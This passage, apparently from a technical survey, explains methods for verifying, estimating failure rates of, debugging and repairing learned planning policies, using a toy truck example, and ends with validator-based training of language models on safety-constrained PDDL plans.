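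*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) uses such diagrams to follow all runs of a policy forwards at once. In each round, the program checks the current set of states for failures and removes goal states. It then splits the set by the action the policy chooses and computes all possible next states. For the truck that sprints at x = 2, the sets are {(0, 4, 0)}, {(1, 3, 0)}, {(2, 2, 0)} and {(4, 1, 0), (2, 1, 1)}. The last set contains a crash, so the policy is unsafe. The computation is exact, so spurious failures cannot occur and no refinement is necessary.

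The hard part is turning the policy into a diagram. Decision trees suit this because they consist of simple comparisons, but adding up many trees can make the diagram enormous. Building the diagram for all possible states usually took far longer than the search itself, so the most successful version computes the policy's choices only for the states the search has just reached.

With limits of 12 hours and 4 GB, the incremental version decided 27 of 30 tree-ensemble policies, and policy predicate abstraction decided 26. The two methods differed more in speed. For one policy that stacks six blocks, the incremental version took 12 seconds and policy predicate abstraction took 2,118. Versions that prepare the whole policy in advance decided two policies that the incremental version could not. For the remaining policy, the search showed only that no failure occurs within 28 steps.

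A forward search under a fixed policy visits only the states that the policy can reach. This gives it an advantage over the backward search for unsafe states, in which decision diagrams ran out of memory. The forward search still depends on the reachable states having a compact diagram, and Schubert and Höller tested it only on tree ensembles, not on neural networks.

### Easier proofs and policy quality

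For formula networks, regression led to four proofs of safety and classification to one, but regression also reduced the average share of runs that reached the goal from 83% to 57%. The drop exceeded 50 percentage points on several of the two-way-line truck tasks. Putrich and colleagues suggest that copying all the scores teaches the network how bad the dangerous actions are, but that a formula network often cannot reproduce the scores accurately enough to act well.

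They argue that this matters less if users choose a policy for each task separately, because a policy may stay in use for years. When they picked the best formula network for each benchmark, ranking first by proofs of safety and then by performance, an average of 82% of runs reached the goal. Four policies were safe, 7 were unsafe and 15 were undecided. This matches the teachers' number of safe policies at almost the same quality, but it takes several rounds of training and verification per task.

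Tree ensembles seem to be a better choice than formula networks, since they performed about as well as their teachers and were still much faster to verify. However, the studies tested the two on different sets of tasks, and how safe the policies are to begin with varies greatly between tasks. The incremental search reached a verdict on 27 tree ensembles and found 26 of them safe. In the formula-network study, 11 of the 12 classification policies that received a verdict were unsafe, as were 12 of the 16 regression policies. Seventeen of that study's 26 benchmarks are the one-way and two-way truck lines, where many of the teachers already failed in sample runs.

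An undecided case is not evidence that a policy is safe. The prover could not decide within 24 hours whether 21 of the neural teachers were safe, and Putrich and colleagues found failing runs for 18 of them just by sampling.

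## Estimating how often a policy fails

A worst-case proof cannot rank policies when every route to the goal carries some risk. Often verification reaches no verdict, as with the 21 neural teachers that Putrich and colleagues could not decide. In both cases, it still makes sense to ask how often the policy fails.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

Fixing the policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states. For the truck that sprints twice, the chain has five states: the start (0, 4, 0), the halfway state (2, 3, 0), the goal (4, 2, 0) and the crash states (0, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 1).

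Let q(s) be the probability that the policy π fails from state s. It is 1 in failure states and 0 in goal states, and elsewhere

q(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · q(s′).

This is the equation for the lowest achievable failure probability without the minimum over actions, because the policy fixes the action. Working backwards gives q(2, 3, 0) = 0.1 and then q(0, 4, 0) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

If a chain has loops, finding the failure probability takes a little algebra. Suppose a robot arm places a block with probability 0.8, drops it harmlessly and tries again with probability 0.15, and breaks it with probability 0.05. If q is the probability that the arm eventually breaks the block, then q = 0.05 + 0.15q, so q = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 0.059.

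Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm solve these equations for chains with up to millions of states. The result is exact up to a small numerical error (*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, 2026). The same program can compute the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve, which shows how much of a policy's failure probability is avoidable. From the truck's usual start, the lowest value is 0, so the policy's entire 19% is avoidable. From (0, 2, 0), sprinting twice also has a 19% chance of failing, but no policy does better.

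The result depends on the probabilities in the model. Storm also accepts models that give a range for each probability. For example, if a sprint crashes between 5% and 15% of the time, the probability of at least one crash in two sprints is between 9.75% and 27.75%. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial that covers this feature.

### COOL-MC

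*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that connects Storm to trained policies. The program takes a model in the PRISM language, a policy and a query. Starting from the initial state, it runs the policy to get an action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. For the truck that sprints twice, it would build 5 of the 50 states. Because the program never analyses the policy's inner workings, it can handle networks far larger than those in the proofs by predicate abstraction.

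*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a later paper on maintaining bridges, applied the same approach to a policy network with four hidden layers of 512 units each. The policy maintains three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget. Each year, it chooses whether to do nothing, carry out minor or major repairs, or replace each bridge. The probability that a bridge fails was 0.0355.

| Task | States and transitions in the whole model | States and transitions under the policy | Time |
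|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 and 39,608 | 252 and 507 | 5 s |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 and 50.9 million | 27,856 and 227,468 | 51 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1.08 million and 118.6 million | 1 million and 29.3 million | 3,332 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3.15 million and 359.8 million | 2.99 million and 89.2 million | Failed after 6,619 s of building |

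The savings vary widely. On the collision grids, the policy rules out few states, probably because the obstacles keep moving whatever the agent does. But it removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough for Storm to handle the 10 × 10 grid on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Without the policy, Storm ran out of memory. Nearly all the time goes into building the chain.

Gross describes the bridge policy's 3.5% failure rate as slightly above the theoretical minimum of 0, which is known because the model was small enough to solve directly. That description is generous, since the bridge fails in about one run in 28 even though some policy avoids failure entirely. The model's probabilities are invented, so we can learn little about real bridges from this figure.

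Once the chain exists, answering further questions about the policy takes little extra work. Gross changed the policy's input so that it always indicated one of the last four years of the plan, and the failure probability rose to 0.075. This suggests that the policy does too little maintenance near the end, when a collapse after the plan ends no longer counts. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) reports a policy that relied mainly on how much intravenous fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours.

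### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability. The 2022 version of COOL-MC checked such a policy by always taking its likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead keep every action with a probability above zero and multiply the two kinds of chance:

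P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a.

If a truck sprints with probability 0.3 and drives with probability 0.7 wherever both actions apply, its most likely action is always Drive, which never fails. Considering only that action would give a failure probability of 0, while the full calculation gives about 0.074.

In the climbing game Crazy Climber, the collision probability was 0 with only the most likely action and 1 with the full policy. This is probably because the query had no time limit, so even a tiny risk that keeps recurring eventually makes a collision certain.

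The full calculation took 1,313 seconds on this game, compared with 146 seconds using the most likely action. On an avoidance task, the times were 1,325 and 1.5 seconds, and both methods gave 0.84. In all four of Gross and Spieker's tests, the stochastic policy could reach exactly as many states as the whole model contained, so leaving out unreachable states did not make the model smaller. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead groups states to calculate upper bounds on the probability of failure within a limited number of steps.

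### Simulate and count

A chain with 10^15 states does not fit in memory, so statistical model checking simulates many runs instead of building the chain, counts the failures and reports their share with a margin of error. The simulator keeps only the current state, so memory use does not grow with the number of runs or the number of states. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to neural policies, and MoGym later built on that work.

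The extended version, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022), treats an inapplicable action as a stall, which is neither a goal nor a failure, so an evaluation should report the shares of all three outcomes. The bridge model instead replaces an inapplicable action with the first available one. The same network can therefore have different failure probabilities depending on how the simulator handles inapplicable actions.

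The test problem in that work is Racetrack, with a vehicle whose attempts to accelerate fail 20% of the time. An engineer can estimate the risk separately for each starting cell and map where the network is dangerous. Some networks were highly unsafe even though the usual measures of learning did not show it.

### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the share of n independent runs that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error, whatever p is:

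P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

To keep this chance at or below δ, it is enough that 2 · exp(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of ±0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,450 runs. The number of runs is the same whether the task has 50 states or 10^15. Tightening the margin to ±0.001 raises it to about 1.84 million.

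Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible p, so it often requires more runs than necessary. For the truck that sprints twice, a normal approximation gives the same margin after about 5,900 runs.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose all n runs succeed. A policy with failure probability p gets through n runs unharmed with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

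p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.003. After 18,450, it is about 0.00016.

More clean runs lower the bound, but never to 0. If one sprint in a million ended in a crash, a truck that sprints once per trip would have a 98% chance of completing 18,450 runs without a crash. A prover could find the crash at once, because it searches for possible outcomes, however unlikely.

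Measuring how often rare failures occur takes many runs because almost none of the runs fail. Showing that the failure probability p is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value takes about 384 million runs, which is more than a year of computing at a tenth of a second per run. An estimate with a margin of ±0.01 cannot distinguish one failure in a thousand from one in a million.

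### Choosing an interval

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) is a Python package that provides these statistics for any environment with the Gymnasium interface, the successor to OpenAI Gym, without needing a JANI or PRISM model. The user can set a margin of error, and the program runs simulations until it reaches that margin. The user can instead set a number of runs or a time limit, and the program reports the margin it achieved.

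The package selects the statistical method automatically. It distinguishes mainly between sound intervals, which contain the true value at least 95% of the time whatever that value is, and standard intervals, which do so only approximately and on average. For a failure probability estimated from a fixed number of runs, the sound method is the Clopper–Pearson interval and the standard one is the normal interval. For other quantities, such as the return, sound methods are available only if the user can give the lowest and highest possible values.

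If all 1,000 runs succeed, the normal interval for the failure rate extends from 0 to 0, as if failure were impossible. This happens because its width depends on the spread of the results, and identical results have no spread. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends from 0 to about 0.0037 (slightly more than 3/n because it is two-sided). PyDSMC still uses standard intervals by default because they are common and need fewer runs. Clopper–Pearson needed about twice as many in Gros and colleagues' experiments, but the sound setting is worth the extra runs for a safety flag.

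Sound intervals can be very wide when the range of possible values is large. For the video game Breakout, 10,000 episodes gave an average score of 25.8 and an interval from 24.8 to 37.5. The upper end is far above the average because scores can reach 864, and a few very high ones could be missing from the sample.

The guarantee also depends on the user giving the correct range of returns. For one driving task, the paper states that the return lies between −100 and 150, but the rewards it defines allow returns up to 250, and the measured average was 209. If the program used the stated range, the guarantee does not hold for its "sound" interval on that task.

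It helps to measure more than one quantity. An agent in a grid with moving obstacles had a collision probability of 0.0 but reached the goal in only 49% of runs, and its average episode was long. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stood still until time ran out.

### Training curves and the best moment to stop

Researchers often judge a policy by its training curve, the average return over recent training episodes. Gros and colleagues compared such curves with separate evaluation runs after each learning step. On the tasks they show, the training curve mostly lay outside the evaluation's confidence interval. The two also peaked at different times, so choosing the policy at the training curve's peak would have given one substantially worse than the best available.

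During training, the agent still tries random actions, and the policy changes over the period being averaged. Start states can also distort the training curve. In the Racetrack work, networks trained from random start cells had shorter trips to the goal, which raised their returns regardless of skill.

The comparison covers only a few tasks, and evaluating after every step is too slow for normal use. Gros and colleagues found cases in which the training curve was good enough, but they say these were rare and that they had to look for them. MoGym's saved Racetrack networks also suggest that the curve is rarely good enough, since they varied widely even though the curve was level.

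When a designer tests many saved policies and picks the one with the fewest failures, those tests tend to underestimate its failure rate. Suppose 100 policies each fail in exactly 10% of runs, and the designer tests each one 100 times. The policy with the fewest failures will typically have about 3, which gives an estimated rate of about 3%. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on fresh runs and report only the results of those runs.

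### Predicate abstraction with probabilities

Policy predicate abstraction can also produce guaranteed bounds on the failure probability. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, add probabilities to the operators and check whether the chance of failure can exceed a limit from any start state. If several operators share a label, the method assumes the worst choice among them.

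In the earlier method, a single run from start to failure was a counterexample, but now one run usually isn't enough. The truck that sprints twice, for example, has two failing runs with probabilities 0.1 and 0.09, which exceed a limit of 0.15 only when added together. A counterexample therefore consists of a start group and a way of settling every open choice between the groups, for which the total failure probability exceeds the limit. The prover checks it by adding up the probabilities of failing paths through the groups, starting with the most likely, until the total exceeds the limit.

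This example counts only crashes as failures and begins with two groups, c = 0 and c = 1. Under this coarse grouping, the truck can sprint repeatedly without making progress, so its highest failure probability is 1. The failing paths have probabilities 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on.

- For a limit of 0.15, the first two paths suffice. Both are possible from (0, 4, 0), so the policy exceeds the limit.
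- For a limit of 0.2, the prover needs the third path, in which the truck crashes on a third sprint. That path is spurious because the truck is at x = 4 after two. The prover adds predicates that separate the positions, the highest failure probability falls to 0.19, and the policy is within the limit.

A path can also be spurious because, as before, the policy would have acted differently. Even when the paths are real, adding their probabilities can overstate the risk of failure, because the paths may require different start states. Suppose two failing paths have probability 0.1 each, but one is possible only with a light load at the start and the other only with a heavy one. Their probabilities sum to 0.2, yet no single start state fails with probability above 0.1. The prover then adds predicates that split the start states.

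The groups can only overstate the probability of failure, so the highest failure probability among them is an upper bound. The total probability of the failing paths that the prover has confirmed from one start state is a lower bound. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1, moves the limit up or down in steps of 0.05, and stops once the interval is at most 0.05 wide. It keeps its predicates when the limit changes.

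### Results for 32 policies

Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of task and policy, using networks with two hidden layers and limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. The tasks are versions of their block, tile and transport problems in which chance can cause a failure, for example when a block drops onto a crowded table. The program finished on 16 of the combinations and narrowed the interval to less than 0.3 on five of the others.

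In ten of the 16 finished cases, the method found that the policy fails with a probability of at least 0.95 from its worst start state. The other six had intervals such as 0.25 to 0.27 and 0.34 to 0.36. The lowest upper bound for any policy was 0.19, so the experiments do not show whether the method can certify a policy that rarely fails. In ten of the unfinished cases, the interval was 0.1 to 1.

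Adding probabilities slowed down the construction of the groups only slightly. Checking counterexamples was harder, and in eight cases the prover had to collect more than 10,000 failing paths. Policies that mask inapplicable actions were the most difficult, and verification ran out of time or memory on 9 of 13.

Five general model checkers, including Storm and PRISM, did much worse. Vinzent and colleagues had to translate each network into the checkers' own languages, and only one of the 32 cases finished. It took 180 seconds, while their own program took less than 80. The comparison did not include COOL-MC, which needs no such translation. COOL-MC might have done better on the smaller tasks, but it would still have had to list every state the policy reaches.

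### Comparing the guarantees

The methods give different kinds of answer for the truck that sprints twice:

| Method | Answer | Guarantee | Can it rule out failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | Unsafe | Holds whatever the probabilities are | Yes |
| Probabilistic model checking | 0.19 | Exact for the model, up to numerical error | Yes |
| Probabilistic predicate abstraction | An interval around 0.19, at most 0.05 wide | Certain for the model, from the worst start state | Yes, with a limit of 0 |
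| Simulation, sound interval | 0.19 ± 0.01 after about 18,450 runs | Correct in at least 95% of repetitions | No |
| Simulation, standard interval | 0.19 ± 0.01 after about 5,900 runs | Correct in roughly 95%, but far less often for rare failures | No |

When a task has more than one start state, simulation normally averages over them, so if one start in 10,000 always leads to a crash, the estimate rises by only 0.0001. Probabilistic predicate abstraction would give a failure probability of 1 for the same policy. The simulation estimate is more useful if the starts really occur at random, but the figure of 1 is more useful if someone, or some earlier part of the system, could keep choosing the bad start.

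## Finding and repairing faulty decisions

A failing run does not show which decision to change. The last decision before the failure may have been the best one available, because the mistake came many steps earlier or because the start state was already unsafe. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, argued that a failure is not a fault in the policy if no policy could have avoided it, so they call a state a bug only if some other policy would do better from it.

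In safety testing, a bug is a state from which the policy can fail although a safe policy exists. Finding a bug doesn't locate the policy's mistake. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state in which the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, although the turn was not a mistake. They therefore look for faults, which are single decisions. The policy's choice π(s) in state s is a fault if s is safe but at least one possible outcome of π(s) is unsafe.

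### Faults in truck runs

Suppose the truck starts with three units of fuel, drives once, sprints and crashes, passing through the states (0, 3, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1). An intact truck is safe only if x + f ≥ 4, and the sum is 3 in both states before the crash. The truck is therefore never in a safe state, so the run contains no fault, even though the sprint ends in a crash.

By contrast, a sprint from (0, 4, 0) is a fault, because the truck could have driven all the way. A decision can be a fault even if it turns out well. If the truck sprints successfully from (0, 4, 0) to (2, 3, 0) and crashes on a second sprint, both sprints are faults, because the truck could have crashed on the first one too.

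A failure can come long after the fault. Suppose the truck had another action, Idle, that burned a unit of fuel without moving. A truck that idles at (0, 4, 0) and then drives three times passes through (0, 3, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) and runs out of fuel at (3, 0, 0). The fault is Idle, four steps before the last state. The final Drive was also a poor choice, since a sprint from (2, 1, 0) succeeds nine times in ten, but it isn't a fault because decisions in unsafe states don't count as faults.

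### Searching for failing runs

Jain and colleagues' testing method starts by collecting failing runs. Simulation finds them slowly when failures are rare, so the method uses fuzzing, a search directed towards failure. The program picks a random start state and follows the policy. When an action has several possible outcomes, the program picks the one that looks closest to failure. Because it ignores the probabilities, it would find a crash at the first sprint even if sprints crashed only once in a million attempts.

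The program measures how close a state is to failure by how far its variables are from satisfying the failure formula. It adds the distances for conditions joined by "and" and takes the smallest for conditions joined by "or". This works well when danger builds up gradually, as when a truck approaches the end of a line that it must not drive past. With a safety flag, the distance doesn't show danger building up, because every truck state that is not a failure state has distance 1, the change needed to turn c from 0 to 1. In such cases, the program can look further ahead until one state is clearly closest to failure or a failure appears.

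Jain and colleagues ran each version of the search 1,000 times on every benchmark. On the non-deterministic tasks, steering found many more failing runs than choosing outcomes at random. Unlimited lookahead found the most but took far longer. The exception was block stacking, where no version found a failing run.

### Deciding whether a state is safe

To find the faults on a run, a program has to decide which states on it are safe, and whether the policy's choices could have led to unsafe ones. Computing all unsafe states backwards from the failure states takes too much memory on these tasks. Jain and colleagues' algorithm, TarjanSafe, instead searches forwards from one state:

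1. If the state is a failure state, or the program has already proved it unsafe, answer "unsafe".
2. If it is a goal state, or the program has already proved it safe, answer "safe".
3. Otherwise, try the applicable actions one at a time and apply these same steps to each outcome. If an outcome is a state that the search is still examining, accept it for now.
4. If every outcome of some action passes, accept the state and skip the remaining actions. If no action passes, record the state as unsafe.

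A search that tries Drive first can start from (0, 4, 0) and reach the goal through (1, 3, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), so it stops without considering Sprint. If it starts from (0, 3, 0), it drives through (1, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0), where Drive empties the tank and Sprint may crash, so it records that state as unsafe. It then returns to (1, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 0), finds that Sprint may crash there too, and records both as unsafe.

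The third step handles cycles. If the truck had the Wait action, waiting at (0, 3, 0) would lead back to the same state, which the search is still examining. The search accepts the action, which is correct because a truck that waits forever never fails.

A state that the search accepts provisionally may still be unsafe. Suppose a truck can only shuttle between two loading bays, A and B, and may crash on the way from A to B. A search that starts at A reaches B, finds that B leads back to A, and provisionally accepts B. It then finds the possible crash and records A as unsafe. B is also unsafe because it leads only to A, so recording B as safe would have been wrong.

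TarjanSafe avoids such errors by using Tarjan's 1972 algorithm for finding strongly connected components, groups of states that can all reach one another. The program tracks whether a state's acceptance depends on an earlier state that it is still examining, and records the state as safe only if it does not. The state where the search entered the group has no such dependence.

The program works backward through a failing run and keeps its records between searches. For almost all of the test states, it decided whether the state was safe in a fraction of a second. It found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and most of these had only one. The remaining runs either began in an unsafe state or exceeded the limits on time or memory. An adapted planning algorithm called LRTDP was slightly better at the hardest proofs that a state is unsafe, but slower overall.

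Jain and colleagues also tested how many of a policy's decisions would have to change along a run to make it safe. From (0, 4, 0), a truck that sprints only at x = 2 needs one change, while one that sprints wherever it can needs three, at x = 0, 1 and 2. Allowing only one or two changes missed many bugs and did not make bugs faster to confirm. One reason is that a change inside a cycle counts each time the cycle repeats, so waiting forever would exceed any limit. However, proving that no single change is enough usually takes much less time than proving that no safe policy exists.

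### An exponential worst case and a remedy

TarjanSafe can be slow because it delays recording states as safe. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain describe a task with d layers of two states each. Every action leads to either state of the next layer, and the last state leads back to the start. Nothing in the task can fail, but all the states belong to one strongly connected component, so the program records none of them as safe until it has finished and examines the same states again on every path. With 20 layers, the task has 42 states and 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths.

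Their alternative, iPI, is a form of policy iteration, which repeatedly checks a policy and corrects it. In each round, iPI examines each state at most once and keeps only the proofs that states are unsafe. It stops when it encounters no unsafe state in a round, or when it has proved the initial state unsafe. In any other round, it proves at least one more state unsafe, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of states. The total time is at most proportional to the number of transitions times the number of states.

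The loading bays show why one round may not be enough. Suppose a depot has one road to A and another to B. The search tries A first, accepts B on the way and then proves A unsafe. Back at the depot, it tries the road to B, which it has already accepted. The resulting policy goes from the depot to B, then to A, and may crash. In the next round, the program has already recorded A as unsafe, so it rejects B and then the depot.

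Schmalz and Jain compared the two algorithms on larger versions of the earlier benchmarks. iPI decided almost every state within a second, with no significant difference from TarjanSafe. They also built a task, based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird circles a track and avoids obstacles forever. For safe states in this task, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. They designed the task to expose this weakness, so the result doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. However, iPI avoids the problem with almost no added running time.

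### Changing the policy at its faults

*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, combines fault analysis with repair. Its method searches for failing runs, finds the faults in them, changes the policy at the states where those faults occur, and repeats. When it finds no new faults, it tries to prove the policy safe, using Jain and colleagues' earlier verifier for ensembles of decision trees. If the proof attempt finds another failing run, the loop continues with that run.

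A repair only has to make the policy choose a different action in the faulty state. The new action may also be a fault, but the loop can find and exclude it in a later round, and exclusions are permanent. The loop therefore always ends with a safe policy if the task is finite, every start state is safe, and time and memory are unlimited.

Decision trees are convenient to repair because each state reaches exactly one leaf per tree. Suppose a truck policy consists of a single tree that tests whether x < 2:

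| Leaf | Score of Drive | Score of Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| x < 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x ≥ 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The policy sprints at (0, 4, 0), which is a fault. Cascioli and colleagues compare two ways to correct it.

One repair is to add a penalty tree that subtracts a large number from the score of Sprint in this state only. The truck then drives to (1, 3, 0), where it still sprints. No run from the start had reached that state before, so the repair has exposed another fault, which takes another round to fix.

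The other is to use an optimisation program to change the scores in the existing leaves by the smallest total amount that corrects all known faults. Here the program could lower the score of Sprint for x < 2 to just under 0.4, which also corrects the choice at (1, 3, 0). If two faulty states share all their leaves but need different actions, the program adds a tree that separates them.

Changing a leaf can also do harm. Before the repair, a truck that started with three units of fuel sprinted to x = 2, then drove, and reached the goal 90% of the time. After the repair, it always drove and always ran out of fuel at x = 3. Fault analysis would not detect this change, because all the states involved were already unsafe.

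### Results of the repair loop

Cascioli and colleagues report results for 21 tasks. Each policy had 20 trees, trained to imitate a neural network. For all but the smallest tasks, they measured the effect on 10,000 start states that the loop had not used. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Starts from which the policy can fail | Runs reaching the goal | Faults | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
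| Eight blocks, version 1 | 1.1% → 0% | 92.0% → 77.7% | 1 | Proved safe |
| Eight blocks, version 2 | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | 15 | Undecided |
| Aircraft-parts logistics, small | 100% → 0% | 85.0% → 100% | 203 | Proved safe |
| One-way truck line, large | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | 11,349 | Undecided |
| Two-way icy line, small | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | 989 | Proved safe |
| One-way icy line, small | 100% → 100% | 88.2% → 90.9% | 23 | No safe policy exists |

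Six of the 21 policies became provably safe. In another eight cases, the tests found no start from which the repaired policy could fail, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. Four more policies improved, but the tests still found starts from which they could fail. Two repair loops ran out of time or memory before producing a repaired policy.

The remaining case, the small one-way icy line, resembles the truck that starts with three units of fuel. A truck on ice may slip past its packages whatever it does, so the verifier found a failing run without a fault, and the loop stopped. Cascioli and colleagues suggest that a future version could set a limit on the failure probability and define a fault as a decision after which the policy can no longer stay within that limit.

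Of the 19 tasks with a repaired policy, goal-reaching improved on 9, stayed the same on 7 and fell on 3. Cascioli and colleagues say block stacking was the only exception to their finding that safety improved without reducing goal-reaching, but their table also shows a small drop on the two-way icy line. In the block tasks, the repaired policies went in cycles. In version 1, a penalty tree for the single fault removed the failures just as well and left goal-reaching at 92.8%.

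On most tasks, however, the wider effect of changing leaves helped. On the large one-way line, the policy could still fail from 95.3% of the starts with penalty trees for 11,349 faults, compared with 1.2% after changing leaves for the same faults.

The study doesn't count how many faults the repairs created. Eight loops ended after two rounds, so the search found no further faults after the first repair. Eleven others took 3 to 22 rounds, and the repairs may have created the later faults, or earlier searches may have missed them.

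Verification took most of the time and often reached its 12-hour limit. Skipping it usually made no difference to the measured safety, but on the small two-way icy line the policy could still fail from 29.3% of the starts without it. Calculating the new leaf values took at most 25 seconds except on the two larger logistics tasks, where one took 45 hours and the other exceeded its time limit.

### Retraining on the faulty states

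A designer could instead train the policy further on the states where it went wrong. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024) describes a version of this for neural networks. When testing reveals unsafe behaviour, a fuzzing program searches for examples of safe behaviour, and the policy trains on them.

Retraining works for any kind of policy that can learn, but Cascioli and colleagues point out that it may leave the faulty decisions unchanged or alter other decisions. If the training reward caused the fault, more training with that reward may reinforce it. For example, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a failure penalty of 0.5, sprinting twice is the truck's best policy, so further practice at (0, 4, 0) would teach it to sprint. Training on examples of safe driving instead would avoid this problem. Cascioli and colleagues did not test whether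 retraining produces better policies than their own method.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also object to retraining because it changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new failures. Their method, ReachECO, repairs controllers that divide a continuous state space into cells and choose one action for each cell. It follows all the states the controller might reach. If some of them lead to failure, it looks for other actions at that step, and if none is safe, it goes back a step and tries again. For the truck that idles and then runs out of fuel, this search would pass (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 0) before replacing Idle with Drive at the start.

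ReachECO changes the controller only in the cells it repairs, and it verifies again from the earliest step that a repair affects. If the search gets back to the initial states without finding a safe alternative, it returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair unsafe controllers on three continuous control tasks.

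## Language models trained and tested on planning tasks with safety constraints

The policies in earlier sections choose one action at a time. A language model can instead read a whole task, in PDDL or plain English, and write a complete plan. Researchers have tested models with up to hundreds of billions of weights this way, while the largest networks in the predicate-abstraction proofs had two hidden layers of 64 units. Researchers therefore check the plans a model writes, rather than the model itself, and use the results to train or rate it.

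### What a validator checks

A validator is a program that carries out a plan on the encoded task, one action at a time. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the validator's checks in a fixed order, and the first check that fails determines the plan's result.

In PDDL3, each action has one outcome, so this example uses a version of the truck task in which Sprint always succeeds. A PDDL3 constraint requires the truck to stop at location 1 for an inspection before it reaches location 4.

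| Plan | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Format error | The task has no such action |
| Drive, Drive, Drive, Sprint | Precondition violation | Sprint does not apply at location 3 |
| Sprint, Sprint | Safety violation | The truck skips the inspection |
| Drive, Drive | Goal failure | The truck stops at location 2 |
| Drive, Sprint, Drive | Success | |

The validator checks the safety constraints only if every action in the plan can be executed. A plan that violates a safety constraint and later a precondition counts as a precondition violation, so a model that writes mostly plans that can't be executed has few recorded safety violations.

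### SafeGen-LLM

Fan and colleagues' SafeGen-LLM uses plans that a planner generated and a validator checked. The problems come from four domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, moving objects with robot grippers, and tightening nuts. The constraints include tightening the nuts in a set order, limiting each worker to one visit to the tool shed, and not using a particular gripper. The problems are small, with three to six blocks or two to three cars.

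Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the checked plans. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes eight plans for each problem, which are rewarded based on the validator's results. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each reward with the group's average and makes plans with above-average rewards more likely. The share of hard problems rises from 5% early in this stage to 40% at the end.

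The main text describes 500 problems per domain for each stage, while the appendix describes the same 500 for both. The test set has another 50 problems per domain. Fan and colleagues call one of their experiments a test of cross-domain generalisation, but the models had trained on all four domains, so the results cover only new problems in familiar domains.

The trained models also solved problems in other input formats. The largest model, trained only on PDDL, solved 95.5% of the test problems in PDDL and 84% in English. Safety violations rose from 0.5% with PDDL to 4% with English.

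### SLoSa

Xu and colleagues use the same four domains but aim for models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. They keep a training problem only if its constraint changes what the model has to do. A planner's original plan must solve the unconstrained problem but violate the constraint, and another plan must satisfy it. The truck's inspection rule qualifies because it rules out "Sprint, Sprint" but allows "Drive, Sprint, Drive".

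To test this choice, they fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on three training sets of equal size. Training on problems without constraints gave 3.5% success, and 80% of the plans that reached the goal broke a constraint. Success was 53% with a set in which half the constraints changed the plan, and 59% with a set in which all of them did. The confidence intervals for the last two results overlap, so the benefit of including constraints is much clearer than the benefit of the stricter selection.

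The GRPO stage begins with mostly short plans and ends with mostly long ones. Easy problems fall from 60% to 10% of the sample, and hard ones rise from 10% to 60%. These are the results of both methods on 200 test cases each:

| Method and model | Success before training | After fine-tuning | After GRPO | Safety violations, fine-tuning → GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen-LLM, Llama-8B | 0% | 72% | 85.5% | 13 → 4 |
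| SafeGen-LLM, Qwen3-14B | 1% | 87% | 95.5% | 8 → 1 |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 59% | 70.5% | 1 → 1 |
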